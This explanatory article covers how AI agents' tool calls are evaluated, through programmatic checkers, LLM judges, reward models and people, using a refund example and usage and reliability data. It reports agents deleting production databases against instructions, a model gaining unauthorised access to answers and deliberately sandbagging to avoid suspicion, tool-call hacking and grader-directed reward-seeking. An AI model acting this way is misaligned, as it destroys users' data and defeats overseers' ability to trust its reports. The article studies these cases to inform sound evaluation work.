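# Judging the tool calls of AI agents: why it matters, what it requires and how it differs from judging reasoning

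## Tool calls, agents and the evaluators that score them

A language model produces text, so it cannot look up an order, send an email or move money on its own. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are ordinary software such as a database search or a payment function. The model requests a tool with a *tool call* (some vendors say "function call"), a structured message that names the tool and gives values for its arguments. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next.

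Agents get some calls wrong, and developers need to find out which. They rarely have time to read every call, so they leave most of the checking to *evaluators*. An evaluator is anything that scores an agent's behaviour, whether a short program, another language model or a person. Research on these evaluators is at an early stage. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) still called training models to score tool use "critical yet underexplored" in *ToolRM*, a paper from IBM Research.

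### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived damaged and asks for the money back. The same order contained a desk, which the customer wants to keep. The lamp cost $40 and the desk $160. The shop has given its agent three tools:

- `find_orders(customer_id)` returns a customer's orders and their contents.
- `refund_item(order_id, item_id, amount)` pays back one item.
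- `refund_order(order_id)` pays back the whole order.

The model never sees the code behind these tools. It sees a *schema* for each one, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose, arguments, types and defaults. A simplified schema for `refund_item` looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "refund_item",
  "description": "Refund a single item in an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
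    "item_id":  {"type": "string"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
  }
}
```

The shop's software sends the model the customer's message together with the three schemas. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the schemas enter the model's input as text, in a syntax the model learned in training, so they take up space in its context, the text it can take into account at once. The guide also recommends an "intern test", which a schema passes if a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets.

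At this point the model has no order number, so it cannot ask for a refund yet. It emits a request for a search instead:

```
{"name": "find_orders", "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-208"}}
```

Then it stops. The shop's software reads the request, picks out the name and the argument, runs the database query and adds the result to the conversation: order 5531, containing a lamp (item 1, $40) and a desk (item 2, $160). The software sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can now emit the call that matters:

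```
{"name": "refund_item",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "5531", "item_id": "1", "amount": 40}}
```

The software again passes the values to the payment system, which refunds the customer $40, and adds a confirmation to the model's context. On its third pass, the model writes a message to the customer without calling a tool, which ends the loop. A *trajectory* is the full record of the run, with its messages, calls and returns in order. Each move by the agent is a *step*, so this trajectory has three: a search, a refund and a message. The *end state* is the condition of the shop's database when the agent stops.

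In a tool call, the model only outputs a request, which software then carries out. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models. This holds even for tools that Anthropic hosts, such as web search, where Anthropic's servers run the code rather than the customer's servers.

Because of this division of labour, the software can check the arguments, ask a member of staff or refuse before it acts on a request. It can also take some decisions away from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that their code already has. For example, if the customer has just picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should have no order argument, and the code should supply the order number.

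The division also separates what the agent writes from what happened. A model can tell the customer that the money is on its way without calling a refund tool. Or it can call `refund_order` with order 5531. That call names a real tool and a real order, the software will execute it without an error, and the shop will pay back $200 for a $40 lamp. The closing message could be identical in each case.

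### From research prototypes to agents that run for hours

Tool calling grew out of work on reasoning. Around 2022 researchers found that language models did better on hard questions when prompted to write out their intermediate steps. ReAct, published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in 2022, combined this written reasoning with tool calls. According to *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), this let a model ground its reasoning in outside information, correct errors along the way and change its plan. Toolformer, published by Timo Schick and colleagues in 2023, taught a model to call tools through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

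Function calling also reached commercial products in 2023, when OpenAI added it to its API. Before that, developers who wanted a model to trigger an action had to extract its decision from free text. Function calling uses a schema to give the decision a fixed format. Anthropic now tells developers that if they are writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision, the decision should have been a tool call.

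Developers still had to connect each tool to each application by hand. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to applications. The owner of a service publishes an MCP server, a small program that lists the service's tools and their schemas and runs the calls it receives. Any agent that follows the standard can use the server. All the major AI companies adopted the protocol quickly, according to Yin and colleagues.

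Runs have since grown longer, though mostly the longest ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

Later in 2026, researchers described much longer runs. In one session of the laboratory agent in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a main agent and the specialist agents under it made 214 tool calls in 2 hours and 38 minutes, while the human operator took 11 turns. The models cost $15.45 to run. Most of the calls read files, wrote files or ran code, and only one was a direct command to laboratory hardware. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that was kept running for tens of hours. It tended to fall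 into idle loops after a few hours, so the researchers restarted it every hour and had it save notes for its next session. Whenever it declared itself finished, their software automatically told it to continue.

### How far agents have spread

Nobody counts all agents. Measured figures come from the usage logs of the laboratories that sell agents, from public code repositories and from public catalogues of tools, and each source has large gaps.

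In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI staff or contractors, studied Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. In one week of June, 60.3% of Codex turns involved at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, which most people would call a chatbot. These percentages count a web search and a file deletion alike, and the researchers call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency. Among people who had used either product in the previous four weeks, only 17.3% of those on business accounts and fewer than 1% of those on personal accounts had used Codex.

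*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls made by coding agents on GitHub's servers from May 2025 to September 2026. The calls come from about 636,000 sessions, each a single run of an agent on a developer's request. Viewing, searching and editing files made up 39.9% of the calls, and shell commands made up another 37.4%. The data leave out private repositories and agents on developers' own machines, and 98.8% of the sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent.

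Apart from a brief spike in late 2025, daily sessions peaked at about 3,000 in early April 2026 and had dropped to about 840 by September. Developers may have lost interest, or moved to running agents like Codex and Claude Code on their own machines, where this method cannot track them. Codex's growth up to June makes the second explanation more plausible, but neither dataset is enough to establish which is right.

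Sessions in AgentLogs average 45.6 tool calls. In the logs of local coding agents used in *TraceLab* (2026), one user request led to about 11 calls on average. The two units are nearly the same, since a GitHub session also answers one request. The averages probably differ because a cloud agent works alone until it has something to submit, while a developer at the keyboard hands over smaller pieces of work. In both datasets, the average request leads to more calls than the user will probably read.

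Agents also leave traces in finished code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that commits (saved sets of changes) attributed to AI made up 1.6% of non-bot activity in the projects it covered in December 2025, and 6.7% three months later. That count misses any agent whose work carries no label. A separate Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

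All of this concerns software, and none of it separates tools that read from tools that change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, drew that distinction for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The study catalogued 177,436 tools on public MCP servers and sorted them by their direct effect. For the minority of servers with download records, it also estimated use:

| Kind of tool | What it does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
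|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Accesses and reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the model | 36.0% | 64.8% |

In the refund example, `find_orders` is a perception tool and the two refund tools are action tools. Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because developers started using general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

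Downloads are a weak measure of use. They record installations, and Stein had to assume that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download records. The data also leave out private tools and the ready-made connections inside commercial chatbots. Stein concedes that the data might mostly show what developers try out rather than what companies run every day. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the 65% is not a share of actual calls.

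The best source on actual tool calls outside a single coding product is a sample of 998,481 that Anthropic drew from traffic on its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. Customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most, so the refund agent belongs to a small part of the traffic. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or some 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That low share is consistent with the prominence of action tools in the UK count, because editing a file is an action and is usually easy to undo.

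The sample covers one company's models, and it over-represents agents that make many calls per task. Anthropic often could not tell whether a call was real or part of a test, and it treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The share of calls with some human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Both studies used language models to classify their data. Stein had a Claude model label the tools, and 14 people then checked 100 tools each and agreed with the labels on direct effect 81% of the time. Anthropic had Claude estimate risk, reversibility and human involvement for each call. Much of what is known about agents' tool use therefore already depends on a language model's judgments.

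Spending data suggest that people still start most of the work. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) studied business customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. If agents worked around the clock, AI use should stay steady at weekends, but Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The weekly pattern is decent evidence that employees start the work, but much weaker evidence that they supervise it, because an employee who launches a run may never look at the calls inside it.

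### Four kinds of evaluator

A *programmatic checker* applies fixed rules. For the refund, a developer could store the right call in advance and have a program compare the agent's call with it, field by field. Or the program could check only the database afterwards, to confirm that it holds one refund of $40 for the lamp and nothing else. Either way, the checker needs a *reference*, which specifies the right call, value or result. Such a checker takes little computing power to run and gives the same verdict every time. Most of the effort goes into writing the references and rules. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has kept several test sets of this kind below 250 tasks. A live shop has no reference, because nobody has written down the right refund before the customer gets in touch.

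An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The developer gives it the customer's message, the schemas, the agent's calls and instructions. Yin and colleagues had a judge score the agent's final result and its trajectory from 1 to 5, and counted a task as solved only if the result got a 5. Agarwal and colleagues asked judges to pick the right one of two candidate calls, and shuffled the order because a judge may favour the first candidate. A judge can work without a reference, and a developer can set one up in an afternoon, but it can misread the request in the same way the agent did.

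A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs. The reward models that Agarwal and colleagues built show how this usually works. They started from an ordinary language model and replaced its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. The input is the list of available functions, the conversation so far and a proposed tool call. The training data consists of pairs, each with a correct call and an incorrect one for the same request. If *r*(*a*) is the score of call *a* and *r*(*b*) the score of call *b*, the model's probability that *a* is the better call is

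P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

Training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high whenever *a* is the correct call. If `refund_item` scores 2.0 and `refund_order` scores 0.5, the gap of 1.5 gives a probability of about 82%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it. A raw score alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a call is good enough to execute. Agarwal and colleagues add a training term that keeps scores centred on zero, which fixes the scale's midpoint but does not turn a score into the probability that a call is correct.

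An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a finished output, and a *process reward model* gives one to each step. Both came out of work on mathematics problems, where the finished output is an answer and the steps are lines of reasoning. Process models can locate an error, but training one requires labels for every step, which take a lot of work to produce. Outcome labels take less work, but they don't guarantee that the steps in between are correct.

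For the refund, a process reward model would score the search, the refund call and the closing message separately. It is less clear what an outcome reward model would score, because several things in an agent's run could count as the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues' outcome reward model scores the tool call, or sequence of calls, that the language model generated, without information about whether $40 or $200 left the shop's account.

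The fourth kind of evaluator is a person. People are slow and costly, so developers often use them to check only a sample of another evaluator's verdicts, as Stein did with the tool labels. People also judge calls live. Claude Code, for example, asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped checking each call in advance and instead watch the run and step in when needed. That can work well for code, where a bad edit is easy to reverse, but a refund may already have been paid by the time anyone steps in.

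### Three uses of a verdict

Developers use verdicts to compare models, to choose or stop an action, and to train.

Comparing models involves running them on the same tasks and counting how often the evaluator approves each one. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking with more than 4,400 test cases, is a well-known example. An evaluator can make a fair number of mistakes and still rank the models correctly, as long as its mistakes do not favour one of them.

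The second use is while the agent is working. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model generates *n* candidate outputs and the software keeps the one that an evaluator scores highest. Suppose the model proposes the right refund call 60% of the time. If four attempts were independent, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. A perfect evaluator would reach that figure, while one that picked at random would stay at 60%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model that has misread the customer's message may well propose `refund_order` all four times, leaving the evaluator no right call to choose. The method suits single tool calls because the model only requests them, so the software can collect four requests and execute one. Sampling whole trajectories is harder, because four complete runs would issue four refunds unless the developer has a copy of the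 shop's systems to run them in.

An evaluator can also veto a call. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, runs a classifier that allows or blocks actions before they take effect. It reviews only a small share of them, because fixed lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed-off environments where a command can do little harm) cover many of the rest. In testing, Cursor's engineers ran the classifier repeatedly on the same cases. When it allowed a case six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the policy or the prompt was too vague. Vetoing is harder than ranking because each verdict has to be right by itself. An evaluator that blocks too much makes the agent useless, but allowing even one wrong call can cost the shop $160.

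In training, the evaluator's scores affect what the model learns. One method is to filter the training examples. Agarwal and colleagues scored a set of examples with their reward model, kept the better ones and obtained stronger models from less data. The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training then doesn't correct mistakes that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator checks only that the customer got the money for the lamp, `refund_order` earns the same reward as `refund_item`, and training doesn't discourage the model from refunding the desk too.

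## The case for judging tool calls, premise by premise

Evaluators take effort to build and money to run. A shop could do without them, read a few transcripts each week and wait for customers to complain. The case for judging the calls themselves rests on four premises:

1. A wrong call changes the world, while a wrong sentence does nothing until someone believes it.
2. Errors accumulate over a long run, and over many runs.
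3. A plausible final message can hide a wrong call.
4. Developers train agents on verdicts, so an evaluator's faults pass to the agent.

Each premise faces a serious objection. The one about accumulating errors is the shakiest, at least in its simple arithmetical form.

### A wrong call changes the world

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, lists a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The advice could cause harm only once an owner believed it and acted on it. An owner who asked a lawyer first would not have been harmed.

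A tool call has no such gap. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* traces the error to a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The agent then used an access token with broad permissions to send the destructive command. The same call wiped the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

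Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from the previous July. An agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the production system. Both stories come mainly from the customers' posts on social media, and they show that this kind of harm happens but not how often.

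Ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the damage. A token that worked only in the staging environment could not have reached PocketOS's production data, and backups stored with another provider would have survived. The loss may also have been less permanent than the headlines suggest. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. If permissions, backups and sandboxes can contain the damage, perhaps nobody needs to judge the calls.

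Permissions determine which tools an agent may use, but do much less to determine whether a particular use is right. The refund agent needs permission to pay refunds because that is its job. The shop could require approval for refunds above $50, which would stop the $200 mistake, but the agent could still refund $40 for a lamp that arrived intact. Backups can restore a database, but they don't recover money or unsend an email.

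Written instructions are weaker still. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked, but ran one anyway. Such a rule protects the database only if something checks each command against the rule before the command takes effect, and whatever does that is an evaluator of tool calls.

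Less dramatic mistakes are probably a better guide to what a shop should expect. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service and has the agent change bookings and issue refunds. They checked the runs for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and exceptions to policy that a customer had talked the agent into. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of runs, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to find the violations, so the figure also includes GPT-4o's mistakes. Still, a permission system would have let most wrong refunds through.

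The premise applies mainly to a small share of calls. A search with the wrong customer number changes nothing in the shop's records, although it can lead to a wrong refund two steps later. Action tools change things directly, but only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and precautions work well for most of the rest.

### Errors accumulate

Suppose that each call is right 99% of the time, that errors are independent and that a single wrong call spoils the run. The probability that 50 calls in a row are right is then

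0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Fifty calls is close to the average for the coding sessions in AgentLogs, which was about 46. To finish 90% of fifty-call runs without an error, the agent would need to get 99.8% of its calls right.

The same arithmetic applies to whole tasks. If an agent handles a certain refund request correctly 90% of the time and eight customers send that request, the probability that all eight get the right refund is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This quantity is called *pass^k*, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. It differs from *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of them does, which for this agent and eight attempts is above 99.9999%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight times and keep the version that works, but a shop needs pass^k because each attempt involves a different customer's money.

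Real agents violate both assumptions. First, they recover from errors. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten wrong calls, its effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of getting through 50 calls rises from 61% to 95%. Agents must be doing something like this in practice. Without recovery, an agent with 99% accuracy would finish a job of 300 calls about one time in twenty, yet by late 2026 agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

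Software development is a favourable setting for recovery, though, because a bad edit often produces a failed test or an error message, and the agent can undo it. Rabanser and colleagues tested recovery from visible faults by making tools time out or return server errors, and most models kept nearly all their accuracy. The test injected faults into 20% of calls, but in the code the researchers print, the test software retries up to three times before it reports a failure. By the probabilities in that code, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return an error to the agent, so the test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. By contrast, a wrong refund returns no error. The payment system confirms `refund_order` just as it confirms `refund_item`, so the agent gets no sign that it has a mistake to correct.

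Errors are not independent either. Imagine one agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and another that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The Princeton study has data on which of these patterns real agents resemble.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several times on the same tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The other was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Results varied from run to run, even though the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero where possible.

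They score *outcome consistency* as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task, and average this over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The figures below are for the airline tasks and come from the pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The last column is calculated from the others.

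| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 of 26 |

The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to 79.5%. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and any other task scores 1, so we can work out how many tasks had mixed results.

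Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, average success rose by 19 percentage points while outcome consistency barely changed. But an agent that fails a task every time gets full credit for consistency, which is why Claude 3 Haiku scores nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro while failing four runs in five. The researchers intended this because they wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy. A shop would care more about how many tasks the agent gets right every time. Going by the figures in the table, GPT-5.2 succeeded in all three runs on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19, a large gain in the kind of reliability a customer would notice.

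By the same counts, GPT-5.5 was more consistent than the simple arithmetic predicts. If it had a 79.5% chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on about half of them, or 13 tasks. It did so on 18 or 19. Its failures cluster on particular tasks, so it looks more like the agent that always fails on the same tenth of its work. Clustered failures are easier to find before launch, because a single test run exposes a task that the agent always gets wrong. Failures on the five tasks with mixed results are harder to find, because an agent can pass the test and later fail the same task for a customer.

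With only 26 tasks, a difference of one mixed task between two models means little. GPT-5.5 was less consistent on open-ended work. Its overall consistency, which also counts how much its steps and costs vary, was 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's page for the model.

A weaker version of the premise still holds, because the expected number of mistakes doesn't depend on whether they are independent. Suppose one call in a thousand is wrong but returns no error. A shop whose agent makes 50,000 calls can then expect 50 such mistakes, whether they are spread over 50 runs or concentrated in five. The agent can't recover from them because, by assumption, it never finds out about them.

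### A plausible final message can hide a wrong call

The premise is that reading the agent's final report often won't catch those 50 mistakes. In the refund example, the agent can send the same closing message whether it refunded only the lamp or the whole order.

A correct final answer can be just as uninformative. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA runs, they found many in which the agent had gone straight to a website that hosts the test's questions and answers, and they have since blocked such sites. An evaluator that compared only the final answer with the reference would have credited the agent with research it had not done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a more deliberate case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task,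 then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The tool calls revealed the access, which would not have been visible in the submitted work.

Asking an agent what it did helps only when someone has a reason to ask. In both database deletions the agent admitted what it had done, but people questioned it because the data was already gone. Nobody questions an agent about a refund that looks normal.

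Agents are also poor judges of their own success. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and calculated how often a successful run got a higher rating than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.57 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.52. Even if an agent reported its confidence honestly, a score of 0.52 would make its ratings almost no help in finding failed runs.

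### Verdicts train agents

Random mistakes by an evaluator slow reinforcement learning, but a blind spot can do lasting damage. Suppose the evaluator gives a reward of 1 for a call it approves and 0 otherwise, and gets one verdict in ten wrong at random. The right refund call then receives 0.9 on average and the wrong one 0.1, so training still favours the right one, only more slowly. An evaluator that never looks at the desk gives both refund calls 1 every time, so no amount of training on those rewards will teach the agent to prefer the right one.

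Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied a blind spot of this kind in agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. Developers usually train such agents with a reward of the form

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer

R_format depends on whether the agent's tool calls and other output are well formed, R_answer depends on whether the final answer is right, and λ sets the balance between them. The reward does not depend on whether the agent used what its tools returned. An agent that already knows the answer, or guesses it, can send a well-formed search, ignore the results and still get the full reward. Ma and colleagues use the term *tool-call hacking* for earning a high reward with calls whose results have no causal effect on the agent's reasoning.

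The researchers started from DeepResearcher, an agent trained with this kind of reward, which had one tool for searching the web and another for reading web pages. They retrained it from scratch with an additional source of information. In the retrained agent, web search made up 94.6% of calls and page reading only 3.2%, even though a search returns just titles, addresses and short snippets. Accuracy, as scored by an LLM judge, fell on five of the seven question sets, for example from 64.3% to 61.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The researchers think the agent searched more and more because searching earned rewards early in training, while nothing in the reward taught it what the other tools were for.

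Lopsided tool use by itself is weak evidence of hacking, because snippets may be enough to answer many questions. In a more direct test for hacking, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and left the surrounding structure intact. DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information it was searching for. They report that this happened consistently, but they give only one example and no rate.

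Their remedy makes the use of evidence part of what the agent is paid for. Every piece of text that a tool returns gets an identifier. From its second step on, the agent must begin by declaring whether the last result was helpful and, if it was, citing the identifiers of the pieces it relies on. The new reward averages three parts:

- **Citation.** A step earns +1 if the declaration is well formed, matches the citations and names only identifiers that exist. Otherwise it earns −1.
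- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The training software takes a step in which the agent called a result helpful, replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and measures the agent's probability of saying "helpful" again. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing. For a result that the agent called unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead.
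- **Answer.** Early in training this part mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

The sensitivity test is useful because an agent can learn to add citations it doesn't use, just as it learned to add searches it doesn't use. The agent earns this part of the reward only if it responds to what the text contains.

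The agent trained this way spread its calls more evenly over the tools and varied them with the task. It beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, scoring 67.2% against 61.7% on HotpotQA and 78.0% against 67.4% on the similar 2WikiMultihopQA. When the researchers added a useless tool to a test with biomedical questions, the original DeepResearcher's score dropped from 38.9 to 31.8, while the new agent's dropped only from 45.6 to 43.9. The new agent described the blanked-out response as unhelpful and tried another tool.

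The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rewards, because Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned the new agent on example runs written by GPT-5. But an agent with the fine-tuning alone reached only 45.5% on HotpotQA, so the rewards probably account for most of the gain. The remedy for the first evaluator's blind spot also depends partly on a second evaluator, the language model GPT-4o-mini, which scores whether the evidence supports the answer. When the researchers removed that score, training became unstable and often collapsed. They did not study GPT-4o-mini's own blind spots as an evaluator.

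The experiments cover one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and only tools that retrieve information. Ma and colleagues left out tools that run code or do mathematics because their failures are usually visible, as a wrong value or an error. A refund tool falls between these two kinds. The wrong payment leaves a clear record in the shop's database, but that record affects training only if the evaluator checks it.

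Tool-call hacking doesn't require the agent to know anything about the grader that scores it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for a more troubling problem they call *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. Such a model is hard to identify from behaviour alone, because it behaves just like a model that aims to do the task as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

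The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

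They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

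Tests of coding style provide evidence against the possibility that the later version had simply become more suggestible. Over 14 tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader rather than users or developers rose on average, though not equally in all of them. Its behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

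The versions of o3 were unfinished, and safety training might reduce the effect. It might also hide the effect by teaching the model that graders reward honesty. That possibility complicates the premise, because removing an evaluator's faults may not be enough. A refund agent trained with a flawless evaluator would make the right calls in training but could still make wrong ones in a shop where the context suggests that nobody checks the amounts.

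### If all four hold, and if one fails

If all four premises hold, developers have good reason to judge an agent's tool calls and their effects as well as its account of them. When an action is hard to reverse, they should judge the call before it runs. They should also hold an evaluator to a stricter standard when they train on its verdicts than when they use it to rank models, because training can turn a rare error that the evaluator misses into a habit of the agent.

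The argument doesn't depend on every premise being true. If the shop could reverse any action at no cost, for example, it would have little reason to block calls in advance. It would still need to find the wrong ones, because it couldn't take back $200 without knowing the money had gone out.

If agents caught nearly all their own mistakes, checking every call would add little in work like coding, and inspecting the finished result would usually be enough. An irreversible call, such as a payment, would still need a check beforehand, because the agent would discover the mistake too late to undo it. Perfectly honest and accurate final messages would make it easy to inspect the work afterwards, but they would also come too late to prevent a mistaken payment.

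A developer who never trains a model on an evaluator's verdicts can ignore tool-call hacking and accept a cruder evaluator. This exempts fewer developers than it seems to, because most build on a model that a laboratory has already trained, often with evaluators the developers have never seen.

Checking irreversible calls before they run needs the least support, because it depends only on the premise that calls change the world. In Anthropic's sample, it would apply to fewer than one call in a hundred. The case for judging every call in every run is weaker and varies with the work. It is strongest where errors are silent and where the verdicts are used in training. Both recommendations are of little use unless an evaluator can tell a right call from a wrong one.

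## What makes a single tool call correct

A tool call has to be right in several respects at once, and the refund agent could get any of them wrong:

| Condition | A mistake that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A call is the right next move | The customer asks how long refunds take, and the agent pays one |
| The right tool | `refund_order` instead of `refund_item` |
| The right arguments | No `item_id`, or a `discount` argument that the tool doesn't have |
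| The right types | The word "forty" as the amount, where the schema requires a number |
| The right values | Item 2, the desk, instead of item 1, the lamp |
| The right number and order of calls | Two refunds for one lamp, or a refund before the search has returned an order number |
| An environment in which the call can work | A refund for a lamp that a member of staff refunded an hour ago |

Models often make a needless call when a tool merely looks relevant. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports on three fine-tuned models and 240 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) that required no tool call. Asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas, one model called `lawsuit_search`. It made 17 such mistakes, and the other two models made 11 and 6. Sometimes the agent should ask a question instead of calling a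 tool. If the customer had bought two lamps and complained about "the lamp", the agent should ask which one before it pays anything.

Tests of this restraint vary in strictness. For some requests in *PluginEval* (2026), any tool call is an error, while for others only a call to one designated tool is. If a shop wrote a test of the second kind with `refund_order` as the designated tool, an agent that refunded the desk with `refund_item` would pass.

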